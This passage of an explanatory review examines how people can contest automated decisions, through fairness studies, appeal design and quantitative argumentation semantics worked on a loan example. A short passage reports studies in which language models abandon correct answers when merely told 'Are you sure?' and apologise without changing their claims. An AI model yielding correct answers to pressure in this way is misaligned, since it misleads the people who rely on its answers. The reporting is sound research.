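Yurrita and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2023 from a crowdsourced experiment on loan approval, which also forms a chapter of the Delft dissertation. They tested explanations, human oversight and a way to appeal, both separately and together. Yurrita Semperena reports that explanations and appeals made both the procedure and the information people received seem fairer to them. There was no evidence that human oversight had an effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes this to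 suggest that the mere presence of human oversight may not be enough to make a process seem fairer.

The two experiments differ in ways that may explain their different results. One concerned moderation and the other loans, and Yurrita and colleagues measured perceptions of information and procedure separately, which could reveal an effect that a broader measure would miss. Together, the results suggest that adding an appeal can improve how people see a decision process but does not always do so.

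A further study in the dissertation looked more closely at human intervention, through interviews followed by a large quantitative survey. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines such intervention much as the EU guidelines do, requiring that the person be able to change the result. This time human intervention did improve perceived fairness. Perceptions also depended on the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Yurrita Semperena concludes that designers should not reduce human intervention to having a person make the final decision. For example, a bank that tells applicants only that "a member of staff was involved" omits most of the details that seem to matter to them.

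All these experiments measured perceptions, and none tested whether an appeal corrected wrong decisions. A bank could make refused applicants feel better treated without approving any more loans. Interviews, by contrast, let people say what they would need to contest a decision.

For another part of the dissertation, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers and whose knowledge of AI varied. The researchers described a risk-scoring system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, similar to one in Amsterdam's public register of algorithms, and asked participants to imagine that it had flagged them. They then asked participants what they would contest, how they would argue their case and what information they would need.

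Participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and act on it, and they wanted to discuss it with officials or with outsiders such as legal advisers. They also asked for support from the organisation and from other people in the same position, and wanted to know who was responsible for each part of the process. The sample was small and the accusation was imaginary, so the interviews cannot show how common these needs are. But the findings fit the results of design workshops with communities that had experienced problems with social media moderation. According to *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021), the workshop participants' designs pointed towards adding representation, improving communication and designing with compassion.

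### When, by whom and about what

Most of the Australian submissions placed contestation after the decision, while Almada and Alfrink et al. want it to start during design. Early consultation can prevent some harm, but nobody can foresee every career break, so people will still need a way to contest individual decisions.

There is also a stage between the two, while the organisation is still deciding a case. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of public services, found that contesting a denial was costly and that applicants might not succeed without support. It highlights procedures that avoid some denials. In the United States, for instance, applicants had a right to provide context before an administrator turned them down because of a criminal record. The bank could likewise have asked about a gap in employment before refusing the loan. The applicant would then have sent the certificate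 at once and might have had nothing to contest.

Another disagreement is over who should bring the challenge. If only the affected person can do so, people with little time, money or knowledge are likely to lose out. Lyons and colleagues illustrate the danger with "robo-debt", an automated system that Australia used for four years to compare welfare payments with tax returns. It generated letters that pressed people to prove they did not owe the government money, although the law required the government to prove the debt. A tribunal overturned some debts, but the government kept using the system. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action. Many of those affected had never contested their debts.

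Several submissions therefore proposed letting lawyers, government bodies or other groups contest a decision on someone's behalf, or letting many people contest decisions together. Discrimination is another reason to allow this, since it is hard to detect from a single case. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publicising individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others with the same problem. Group challenges cannot replace individual ones, however, because a class action over how the bank treats career breaks might change its policy without anyone reading this applicant's certificate.

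Researchers also differ over whether people should contest only the outcome or also the process behind it. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that explanations must go beyond outcomes and include the reasons for developing and deploying the system. Leofante and colleagues reply that technical explanations of a model may already be useful. They describe an applicant who took career breaks for parental leave. A list of influential factors would mention only the breaks, but an explanation of the model's rules would show that any break counts as a lack of continuous employment. The applicant could then object that the rule is biased against people who take parental leave.

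How much of the process an explanation must cover depends on the objection. The applicant with the training certificate needs to know only that the break was decisive. Someone who objects to a bank using employment history at all, or to it automating lending, needs to know the bank's reasons for doing so, which are not in the model's rules.

### Six design needs

These frameworks and studies support the following list, though the evidence for most items comes from proposals, interviews and workshops rather than tests of working procedures.

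1. **Intelligible reasons.** The affected person can understand what determined the decision and why the decision-maker considers it justified.
2. **A channel.** The decision-maker tells people how to lodge a challenge, and the procedure is clear, affordable and easy to find.
3. **Help.** The affected person can get assistance in understanding the decision and preparing a challenge, and can have a representative or join with others.
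4. **A person who answers.** Someone with the competence and authority to change the decision deals with the challenge and takes responsibility for the result.
5. **A reasoned reply.** The reply addresses the grounds that the affected person put forward and explains why the decision-maker accepts or rejects them.
6. **A remedy.** If the challenge succeeds, the decision-maker makes a new decision, reverses the effects of the old one or compensates the affected person.

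## Why is argumentation proposed as the mechanism?

The case for meeting these needs with computational argumentation comes mainly from a position paper by Leofante and colleagues. They start by listing what any contestable system would have to contain. The bank needs a model that turns an applicant's details into a decision, a method for explaining that decision, a redress method that puts things right when a challenge succeeds, and a way to interact with the challenger. The challenger needs a way to interact with the bank and a way to produce grounds for the challenge. A person may only need to know why the career break happened to produce those grounds, but the challenger could also be another automated system.

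### Three targets for a challenge

Leofante and colleagues illustrate their account with a lending model that has three rules:

- An applicant who is employed and has had no career breaks counts as continuously employed.
- An applicant who is continuously employed gets the loan.
- An applicant who is not continuously employed does not get it.

Someone refused under these rules could contest any of three things.

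| Target | What the challenger disputes | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The refusal, whatever the reason for it | None, though one makes the challenge stronger |
| The reasoning in this case | A step from the applicant's details to the refusal, such as treating their training as a gap in employment | The steps the model took for this applicant |
| The whole model | A rule as it applies to everyone, such as the strict definition of continuous employment | How the model works in general |

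A bank manager or regulator who can inspect all the rules may be better placed than an applicant to contest the whole model.

A list of influential features can help someone contest the output but, as in the earlier example of parental leave, it leaves out the model's rules. LIME, a widely used tool that estimates how much each feature counted towards a particular result, could produce the same list for quite different models. One model might use the three rules above, while another might have learned from past loans that people with breaks miss more repayments. The applicant would need to challenge a definition in the first model and a statistical generalisation in the second, but cannot tell from the list which model the bank used. The list also covers only one applicant, which is a further problem for anyone challenging the whole model.

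### The case for argumentation

Leofante and colleagues describe computational argumentation as "ideally and uniquely suited" to cover every part of a contestable system, and support this with a survey of existing work. Researchers have represented several kinds of model, including some neural networks, as argument graphs, and can extract the arguments that mattered most to use as explanations. Methods for redress include adding arguments, forgetting them and finding changes that would force a particular conclusion. Interaction can take place through formal dialogues in which the parties try to persuade each other or share information. In one such system, by Rago, Li and Toni, each party has its own argument graph, so the challenger's grounds take the same form as the system's reasons.

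Argumentation is attractive because one representation could serve every purpose. For example, "The break was training the employer asked for" would be the applicant's ground for contesting the decision, their contribution to the dialogue, and the attack the system uses to recompute the verdict.

However, the survey shows only that tools exist for each part, mostly in separate projects, not that they work together. Leofante and colleagues concede that complete systems would take "considerable engineering work", including software that can handle very large argument graphs, and they leave evidence for their claim to future work. The redress methods also help only with models that can be represented as arguments.

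The word "uniquely" is harder to defend because the paper does not compare argumentation with other approaches. One of the paper's own examples, FIND, lets users contest a whole trained text classifier without an argument graph. It shows them a word cloud for each of the classifier's internal features and lets them switch off any feature they object to.

Two systems have since combined several of the parts. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents a web application that revises its decision when users change base scores or add arguments. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that builds general argument graphs from policy documents and lets users correct the graphs. In both, a language model writes the arguments and the graph produces the decision. Neither has to translate another model into arguments, but a bank would have to give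 up its existing credit model to use either system.

### Recourse, prompting and a plain appeal

Recourse is another way to handle the refused loan, but it treats the refusal as correct. Its counterfactuals vary only the features that the bank's model uses, so if the model has no field for the reason for a career break, no counterfactual will include training as that reason.

Counterfactuals can sometimes expose an error in the data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too high a debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her what ratio would have qualified, she could see that hers already did and that the record must be wrong. But the bank might instead give her a counterfactual about something else, so it would be simpler and more reliable to check its data with her directly. For other kinds of error, Huang and Grote suggest letting people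 ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker. The limit protects private data and makes it harder to reconstruct the model from its answers.

Freiesleben and colleagues find a more general weakness. Suppose the bank says that a break one month shorter would have secured the loan. The applicant might object that two such similar people should get the same answer. Even if so, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and for anchors, which are sets of conditions sufficient for the model's decision. Combined with sound human intuitions, these methods can show that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, but not that this refusal is wrong.

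Freedman and colleagues object that if the bank used a language model, asking it to reconsider could not be guaranteed to have the intended effect, because language models are random. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested a challenge that gave no reasons. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, when allowed a full reply, corrected 43 per cent of its wrong answers but abandoned 14 per cent of its right ones.

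Whether such a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k.

This model started at 66 per cent accuracy and gained 5.7 points. At the same rates of correction and abandonment, the challenge would have lowered accuracy if the model had started above c / (c + k), or about 76 per cent. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens (a few sentences), the model corrected only 12 per cent of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared. The effect of a challenge can therefore depend on something as irrelevant as the permitted length of the reply, though these results do not show how a stronger model would respond to a training certificate.

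Whether the answer changes after a challenge also depends on the model. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models, all from before the current generation, on questions of fact, explanation and advice. The share of replies that abandoned the original claim ranged from 0.8 to 40 per cent across models. The models apologised in a third of replies but kept their original claim in 59 per cent of those, so the applicant could infer little from an apology about whether the decision had changed.

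A decision-maker that changes its mind too easily is as flawed as one that never does. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a legal decision-maker must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the more skilful advocate. They test language models on this by giving them the same hard appeal cases with arguments from stronger and weaker advocates. By that standard, the loan decision should depend on the certificate, not on how well the applicant writes.

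An argument graph partly meets this standard. Once the arguments, links and base scores are fixed, a gradual semantics always gives the same result, and researchers can prove how certain changes will affect it. But if a language model sets the base score of the applicant's argument, the argument's wording may still influence the verdict through that score.

An appeal to a person needs no graph. A loan officer could read the certificate, phone the employer and grant the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues note that people can easily consider new kinds of evidence, as when a professor who suspects a student of cheating looks at the student's drafts and handwritten notes. Formal systems need more preparation. Freiesleben and colleagues criticise Algocate, an earlier tool by Henin and Le Métayer for contesting decisions by appeal to norms, because it requires a complete logical statement of those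 norms and a ranking of argument strengths. A QBAF does not need a complete set of norms, but someone must still turn the certificate into an argument, link it to the bank's reason and give it a base score.

In return, the bank would have a record of how it treated the certificate, and the next applicant with a similar break could ask for the same treatment. A duty to give written reasons would provide much of this without a graph. The graph would add the most at a bank with thousands of similar cases and several reviewers who might decide them differently. The bank would still need the reviewers, since EU law lets the applicant ask for a person to intervene.

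### Checking the rules or arguing about them

Some researchers have proposed formal contestation procedures that do not require the model to be built from arguments. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) treats a contest as a request to check whether the system followed its rules in a particular case. The organisation first draws up a "compliance contract". Its lawyers and developers collect the relevant laws and policies, turn them into conditions a computer can check, and discuss them with others in the organisation and, where possible, with users and regulators.

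Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30 per cent after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The German regulator investigated and cleared the airline. A contract that addressed the regulator's concerns might contain two conditions:

- Cheaper tiers of seats must sell out before more expensive tiers go on sale.
- The price range of a tier must stay within 30 per cent of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years.

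If a passenger contested a fare, a monitoring program would test the fare against these conditions. The program would need records of the inputs, relevant events such as when each tier sold out, and the version of the algorithm in use at the time.

At the bank, this procedure would catch a refusal that broke the lending policy without the applicant having to find the breach. But if the contract said that any career break makes employment discontinuous, the check would confirm the refusal despite the certificate. Aler Tubella and colleagues, whose proposal does not use argumentation, expect their approach to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world. The reason for a career break is an outside fact that the contract would have to anticipate.

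Three of the four researchers later gave it a central part. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, treat a contest as a dialogue in which the affected person and a representative of the decision-maker take turns to put forward arguments. Each argument has a premise and a conclusion. For the loan, the dialogue might go as follows:

1. The bank states that it should refuse the loan, without giving a reason.
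2. The applicant denies this, which has the same effect as asking why.
3. The bank replies that it should refuse because employment was not continuous.
4. The applicant argues that training requested by an employer counts as employment, and offers the certificate as evidence.

At each turn, a successful argument reverses the provisional verdict. The applicant wins if the bank runs out of strong enough replies first, and the refusal stands if the applicant does. Unsupported statements are the weakest arguments, and arguments based on directly observed facts, such as a date of birth on an identity card, are generally the strongest. How strong the others are depends on the context. For example, if the lending policy explicitly made an exception for training, the applicant's argument would be stronger than the bank's.

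Here the arguments structure the dispute, and the model remains a black box known only by its inputs and outputs. A bank could therefore keep its credit model, but its representative could also defend the refusal with a reason the model never used. Dignum and colleagues mention a prototype automated arbitrator for such dialogues. They leave open what rights people should have in the process, which types of argument it should support and how a successful appeal should create obligations.

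### The case restated for language models

Argumentation systems used to depend on experts writing the arguments and rules by hand, but language models can now write them from ordinary text. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) restates the case for argumentation in light of this change. Rago and Toni worked on both this paper and the 2024 position paper, so it develops the earlier argument rather than supporting it independently.

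The proposed architecture strictly separates generating arguments from evaluating them. A language model generates the arguments and the links between them, and a separate program evaluates them under a fixed semantics. Each argument includes a pointer to the passage it came from. Whenever someone edits the graph of arguments, the program recomputes all the results. In a medical example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms fit a condition and the drug treats that condition effectively. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, which attacks the second argument, and the recommendation may change to avoiding the drug.

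In the loan example, the pointers would let the applicant see which record the system based its claim on that employment was not continuous. They would help expose a claim the language model had made up, but not a forged document, because it would have a pointer too. Mistakes can also build up before the evaluation starts. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which language models did well on separate steps of preparing an argumentative essay, but worse when the steps were chained together.

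Existing benchmarks mostly test such steps in isolation. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore leave four questions for future evaluations:

- Does the system save time, or does checking and correcting its arguments take longer than working without it?
- Do people and the system together make fewer errors, and justify their decisions better, than either would alone?
- How easily can people find and correct mistakes, and do the corrections carry through the graph properly?
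- Does the system reduce the mental effort required or add to it?

They have in mind professionals such as physicians and scientific reviewers, who could learn the system through repeated use. A loan applicant might see an argument graph only once, with no training and with the loan at stake.

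## How does each kind of challenge change the verdict?

The score behind the refused loan is simple enough to recompute by hand. The claim has a base score of 0.5. The employment argument ("employment was not continuous", 0.8) attacks it, and the income argument ("income covers repayments", 0.6) supports it. Under DF-QuAD, the claim scores 0.4, and the bank refuses the loan because it lends only above 0.5. The applicant can try to change the score by adding an argument, removing the attack or disputing a number.

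### Three challenges to the refusal

The certificate gives the applicant an argument to add, that the break was training the employer asked for. Suppose this training argument enters the graph as an attack on the employment argument, with a base score of 0.7. Nothing attacks or supports it, so its strength is also 0.7, and the new results are:

- employment argument: 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24
- claim: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.24) = 0.68

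The bank now grants the loan. The employment argument keeps its base score of 0.8 because the applicant has not denied the break, but it has lost most of its strength.

Removing the attack is a more radical challenge. The applicant argues that a career break is no reason to refuse anyone a loan. If the bank agrees, it deletes the link between the employment argument and the claim. The employment argument still has a strength of 0.8 but no longer affects the claim, so the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

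The applicant might instead accept that the break matters and object only to the base score of 0.8, perhaps because the break was short. Lowering the score to 0.5 puts support ahead by 0.1 and the claim at 0.55, just enough for the loan. Freedman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a language model wrongly judged a claim false. A user who notices a fallacy in the attacking argument can lower its base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true.

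In some frameworks, people can also dispute an edge weight. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, multiply each attacker's or supporter's strength by the weight of its link before combining them. They interpret a base score as prior belief in an argument and an edge weight as the argument's relevance. An applicant who says the dates are wrong is disputing the base score, while one who says that a short break has little bearing on repayment is disputing the weight. In this graph, the two challenges can have the same effect. A weight of 0.625 on the attack gives 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so the claim again ends at 0.55, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as removing the attack. The effects would differ if the bank also used the employment argument to set a credit card limit, because a new base score would affect both decisions, but a new weight on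 the link to the loan would affect only the loan.

All these challenges work by reducing the force x with which the employment argument attacks the claim. The claim's strength is 0.8 − 0.5x, so the bank lends only if x is below 0.6. For a rebuttal of strength r, x = 0.8 × (1 − r), which gives

claim = 0.4 + 0.4r.

The rebuttal must therefore score above 0.25, so whoever sets its score can decide the case. At exactly 0.25 the claim reaches 0.5, which is not above the cut-off, and at 0.2 it reaches only 0.48. A rebuttal with a score of 1 has the same effect as removing the attack.

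The bank can add arguments too. It might reply that the certificate is undated and give this reply a base score of 0.8. The training argument then falls from 0.7 to 0.14, the employment argument recovers to about 0.69, and the claim drops to about 0.46. Any reply with a base score of about 0.64 or more restores the refusal.

The result also depends on where the applicant's argument is attached. Someone at the bank might record the training as direct support for the claim instead of as a rebuttal of the employment argument. With the same score of 0.7, the two supporters then combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, and the claim's final score is 0.54 instead of 0.68. As a supporter, the argument needs a score above 0.5 to change the verdict, twice what it needs as a rebuttal.

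### The same challenges under quadratic energy

Quadratic energy semantics can reach a different verdict from the same arguments and scores. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, explains it through a physical picture: attackers push an argument's strength towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and a force like gravity pulls it back to its base score. The final strength is the point where these forces balance. For an argument with base score v₀, the calculation is:

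- E = sum of supporters' strengths − sum of attackers' strengths
- h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive, and 0 otherwise
- strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × h(E) − v₀ × h(−E)

At most one of the last two terms is nonzero, depending on which side is ahead. Squaring reduces the effect of small differences. For example, h(0.1) is about 0.01, while h(1) is 0.5.

For the rebuttal of 0.7, h(0.7) = 0.49 / 1.49, or about 0.33. This lowers the employment argument to about 0.54, compared with 0.24 under DF-QuAD. Support then exceeds attack by only 0.06, so the claim ends at about 0.502 and the applicant narrowly gets the loan.

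When the rebuttal scores 0.4, the two semantics disagree. DF-QuAD reduces the employment argument to 0.48 and gives the claim 0.56, so the bank lends. Quadratic energy leaves the employment argument at about 0.69 and the claim at about 0.496, so the bank refuses. For the bank to lend under quadratic energy, the rebuttal must bring the employment argument below 0.6. This requires h(r) > 0.25, or r² > 1/3, so the rebuttal must score above about 0.577.

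| Challenge | Claim under DF-QuAD | Claim under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.481 |
| Training rebuts the employment argument, score 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.496 |
| Training rebuts the employment argument, score 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.502 |
| Training supports the claim directly, score 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.600 |
| Attack removed | 0.80 | 0.632 |
| Employment argument's base score lowered to 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 |

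The better place for the training argument also depends on the semantics. Under quadratic energy, the argument needs a score above 0.577 as a rebuttal but only above 0.2 as direct support. Under DF-QuAD, the rebuttal has the lower threshold. An applicant would have to know which semantics the system uses to decide how best to use the certificate.

The two rules agree about removing the attack or lowering its base score because, when the claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, both grant the loan exactly when the supporter is stronger than the attacker. They can disagree once a challenge passes through another argument or one side has several arguments. Freedman and colleagues found results that fit this pattern when they ran both rules on 22 combinations of language models and sets of factual claims. With a neutral base score and one argument on each side, accuracy was identical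 in every combination. When they added a second layer of arguments, accuracy differed by up to four percentage points. Equal accuracy alone would not show that the rules agreed on each case, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

Quadratic energy also limits the effect of a single rebuttal. Since h(1) is 0.5, even a rebuttal of strength 1 only halves the strength of the argument it attacks. If the income argument scored 0.4 instead of 0.6, no single rebuttal of the employment argument could get the loan approved, however conclusive the certificate. With the same graph under DF-QuAD, a rebuttal of strength 1 would raise the claim's strength to 0.7.

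Several weak arguments can succeed where one fails. Three rebuttals scoring 0.1 each are enough under DF-QuAD, and six under quadratic energy. In *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Potyka and Booth object to this kind of accumulation in semantics that add up strengths. In their example, many reviews that call a film's acting acceptable should not add up to a verdict that the acting was great. In the loan example, the bank would need to stop an applicant from entering the same certificate three times in different words.

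Formal principles do not settle which semantics is right. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) check semantics against twelve principles from the literature. Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve and DF-QuAD satisfies seven, yet they criticize both. They object that quadratic energy depends only on the difference between attack and support. If every argument has strength 1, 102 attackers against 100 supporters have the same effect as two attackers against none, although the first debate is almost evenly balanced.

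Alfano and colleagues also report that four semantics give one small graph scores of 0.19, 0.37, 0.41 and 0.62, the first two from DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. Only the 0.62 is above a cut-off of 0.5, but the formula they print for that semantics gives about 0.35. So the graph is poor evidence that different semantics can produce opposite verdicts, though the loan with a rebuttal of 0.4 shows that they can. The choice of semantics is part of the lending decision, and a bank that could choose the semantics after seeing the certificate could choose the verdict.

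### Two guarantees about direction

Some results hold whatever the particular scores. Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make a semantics contestable, both of which rely on a distinction between pro and con arguments. To classify an argument, one follows its path to the claim and counts the attacks along the way. An even number makes it a pro argument and an odd number makes it a con argument. The income argument is pro, with no attacks on its path. The employment argument is con, with one, and the training argument is pro, with two, because it attacks an attacker. (One worked example in the paper labels an argument with a single attack as pro, but the definition and the proofs count as described here.)

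Base score contestability means that raising a pro argument's base score never lowers the claim's strength, and raising a con argument's base score never increases it. Argument relation contestability means that adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it. Both properties assume that the rest of the graph stays the same. They also work in reverse, so lowering the employment argument's base score or removing the argument can never hurt the applicant.

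Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties, starting with a single link. If an attacker becomes stronger, its factor (1 − v) in the formula shrinks, so the combined attack rises or stays the same, and the attacked argument's strength falls or stays the same. A stronger supporter has the opposite effect.

A change in an argument's strength keeps its direction when it passes through a support and reverses when it passes through an attack, so after an even number of attacks it has its original direction. For example, strengthening the training argument weakens the employment argument and so strengthens the claim.

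The second property follows from the first. An argument of strength 0 has no effect, because its factor is 1 − 0 = 1. Adding the training argument with a score of 0.7 therefore has the same effect as including it at 0 and then raising its score to 0.7.

These properties give an applicant safeguards that asking a language model to reconsider does not. But they guarantee only the direction of a change, and they allow a change of zero. A semantics that always returned the claim's base score, whatever the arguments, would satisfy both.

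### Why a sound challenge may change nothing

Suppose the bank also refuses because the applicant is in default on another loan, and gives this default argument a base score of 1. The combined attack is then 1, whatever the strength of the employment argument, and the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.3. Rebutting the employment argument with the certificate, or removing it altogether, leaves the claim at 0.3, even though the applicant is right about the career break.

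The bank could reasonably say that a default alone is enough to refuse a loan. The case is harder when the employment argument also has a strength of 1, because each attacker then hides the other's effect. One way to explain a verdict is to delete each argument in turn and measure how much the claim's strength changes. Deleting either attacker here leaves the claim at 0.3, so neither appears to contribute anything, although deleting both would raise it to 0.8. An applicant given this explanation would see no reason to contest either argument, but would have to defeat both to get the loan.

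*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) shows that under DF-QuAD this measure can attribute a change in the claim to none of the arguments. A measure based on Shapley values, which averages an argument's effect over all combinations of the others, avoids this. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) extends such measures to several arguments at once, which would show the joint effect of the two attackers.

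Freedman and colleagues also define strict versions of their two properties, in which a pro challenge must raise the claim's strength and a con challenge must lower it. DF-QuAD fails these, and the default argument is a counterexample. According to their supplement, quadratic energy satisfies them unless the claim's strength is already 1. With the default argument in the graph, the rebuttal of 0.7 raises the claim's strength under quadratic energy from about 0.20 to 0.27, but the bank still refuses.

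However, the condition in the supplement is too loose. Suppose the employment argument has a base score of 1, a payroll record supports it with a strength of 1, and the training argument attacks it with a strength of 0.7. Support still exceeds attack, so the employment argument stays at 1 under quadratic energy. The claim stays at about 0.43, well short of 1, although the applicant has added a pro argument. Potyka and Booth prove a related strict result for a class of semantics that includes quadratic energy, but they require base scores strictly between 0 and 1.

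With that restriction, DF-QuAD also satisfies the strict versions, because no strength can reach 0 or 1 and every change has some effect. A bank could therefore prevent complete masking under either semantics by never assigning a score of exactly 0 or 1. The improvement may be tiny, though. If the default argument scored 0.99 instead of 1, the rebuttal of 0.7 would move the claim under DF-QuAD from 0.301 to 0.304.

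Even the strict versions do not guarantee that a challenge will raise the claim above the cut-off. A rebuttal of 0.2 raises the claim from 0.4 to 0.48, as the property requires, but the applicant still does not get the loan. Such a guarantee would be undesirable, since any applicant could then win by adding a trivial argument.

### When one argument both helps and harms

The proofs assume that the graph is a tree, in which every argument has exactly one path to the claim and there are no loops. But real evidence often affects a decision in more than one way. Employers who pay for a course may reclaim the cost if the employee leaves, so proof of the training could also suggest a debt. Suppose the bank adds the argument "the applicant may owe course fees", with a base score of 0.1, as an attack on the claim. The training argument now attacks the employment argument and supports the debt argument.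 Its path through the employment argument contains two attacks and its path through the debt argument contains one, so it is both pro and con.

Under DF-QuAD, the claim's strength now depends on the training argument's score as follows:

| Score of the training argument | Employment argument | Debt argument | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not submitted) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
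| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

The argument helps more as its score rises to 0.375, then helps less, and above 0.75 submitting the certificate hurts the applicant's case. Under quadratic energy, it does harm at any score above 0, because its support for the debt argument outweighs its attack on the employment argument. At 0.7, for example, it lowers the claim from about 0.46 to 0.45.

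Kampik and colleagues use a more abstract example to show that there may be no single answer to whether an argument helps a claim. In their example, one argument affects the claim through one supporting path and two attacking paths. Under DF-QuAD, raising the argument's base score from 0 to 0.5 lowers the claim's strength from 0.5 to about 0.37, and raising it further makes the claim's strength rise again. At a base score of 0.5, either deleting the argument or making it stronger would therefore strengthen the claim. They give a similar example for quadratic energy.

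A bank could restore the tree by entering the training argument twice, once for each path. The two properties would then hold for each copy separately. But both copies depend on the same certificate, so the applicant could not strengthen one without strengthening the other.

Some challenges cannot backfire even when the graph is not a tree. Yin and colleagues state their result about base scores only for arguments linked by a single path, but their result about edge weights holds for any graph without loops. Lowering the weight of a direct attack on the claim can never weaken the claim, because nothing else in the graph changes. An applicant who disputes the relevance of the career break therefore avoids the risk that comes with submitting the certificate.

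A challenge can also create a loop, which can prevent DF-QuAD from giving the claim a final strength. If the employer denies having asked for any training, the denial and the training argument attack each other, so DF-QuAD has to update the strengths repeatedly until they stop changing. If both arguments have a base score of 0.7, they settle at about 0.41 each, the claim reaches about 0.56 and the bank lends. If both have a base score of 1, each update switches them both from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, and the claim never gets a final strength. Quadratic energy does settle in this case, with both arguments at about 0.68.

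Potyka and Booth found the same contrast in a graph of sources and the claims they make, where the strengths kept cycling under DF-QuAD but settled under quadratic energy. Updating the strengths continuously instead of in steps stopped the cycling there, but they had no proof that it always does. In *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, Wang and Shen (2026) propose another semantics, in which strengths always settle, even in graphs with loops. A bank that adopted it would again be changing the rule for how much a rebuttal counts.

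### Comparison with Dung's framework

In Dung's framework, a challenge either reverses the verdict or leaves it unchanged. The training argument alone was enough to reverse the refusal under grounded semantics, because arguments have no scores that could make the rebuttal too weak. Removing the attack also reverses the refusal, because the employment argument, though still accepted, no longer counts against the loan. The third challenge has no equivalent here because the framework has no numbers to dispute.

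An unanswered second attack has the same effect as the default argument with a strength of 1. The claim stays rejected until the applicant answers both attacks. After the employer's denial, however, the loan is still refused under grounded semantics but granted under DF-QuAD with scores of 0.7.

DF-QuAD includes Dung's all-or-nothing behaviour as a special case. If every base score is 1 and the graph has only attacks and no loops, every strength is 1 or 0, and the arguments with strength 1 are exactly those in the grounded extension. Quadratic energy does not reduce to Dung's framework in this way. Alfano and colleagues calculate that an unanswered attack of strength 1 lowers an argument with a base score of 1 to a strength of 0.5.

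The bank's cut-off turns the graded result into a yes or no, but a rebuttal too weak to change the decision alone can still help change it. Under DF-QuAD, an applicant's first rebuttal, scoring 0.2, raises the claim to 0.48, and the bank refuses the loan. If a letter from the employer adds a second rebuttal scoring only 0.1, the two combine to 0.28, the claim reaches about 0.51, and the bank grants the loan.

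## Can the system work out which change would reverse a decision?

An applicant has to guess which number to dispute and then see whether the recomputed verdict is better. A program can also start from the verdict someone wants and look for numbers that would produce it. Yin and colleagues call one version of this the contestability problem, which is to find edge weights that give a claim a desired strength while the arguments, links and base scores stay fixed.

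Changing the weights can move a claim's strength only within limits. A claim is strongest when every support in the graph has a weight of 1 and every attack a weight of 0. It is weakest when its direct supports have a weight of 0, its direct attacks have a weight of 1, and its direct attackers are as strong as possible. Yin and colleagues prove that any strength between these two limits is attainable, because strengths change continuously with the weights. For the loan under DF-QuAD, the limits are 0.1 and 0.8, so a bank that required a strength above 0.8 would refuse this applicant whatever the weights.

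The paper's example seems to fall outside the limits. A user of a film recommender thinks that a film's score of 0.83 is too high and wants 0.3. According to the published figures, the film's base score must be at least 0.78 and the only argument against the film has a strength of 0.02, so no choice of weights could bring the film's score below 0.77. The user is really disputing the base score, which this method does not change.

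### Sensitivity to each link

To find suitable weights, the method measures how much the claim's strength responds to each link. Yin and colleagues define this sensitivity as a gradient. If a small change ε in one link's weight changes the claim's strength by Δ, the sensitivity is the limit of Δ/ε as ε approaches 0. With a weight of wₐ on the attack from the employment argument and wₛ on the support from the income argument, the loan claim's strength is

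claim = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 × wₛ − 0.8 × wₐ).

The sensitivity is therefore −0.4 for the attack and +0.3 for the support. Lowering the attack's weight by 0.1 raises the claim by 0.04.

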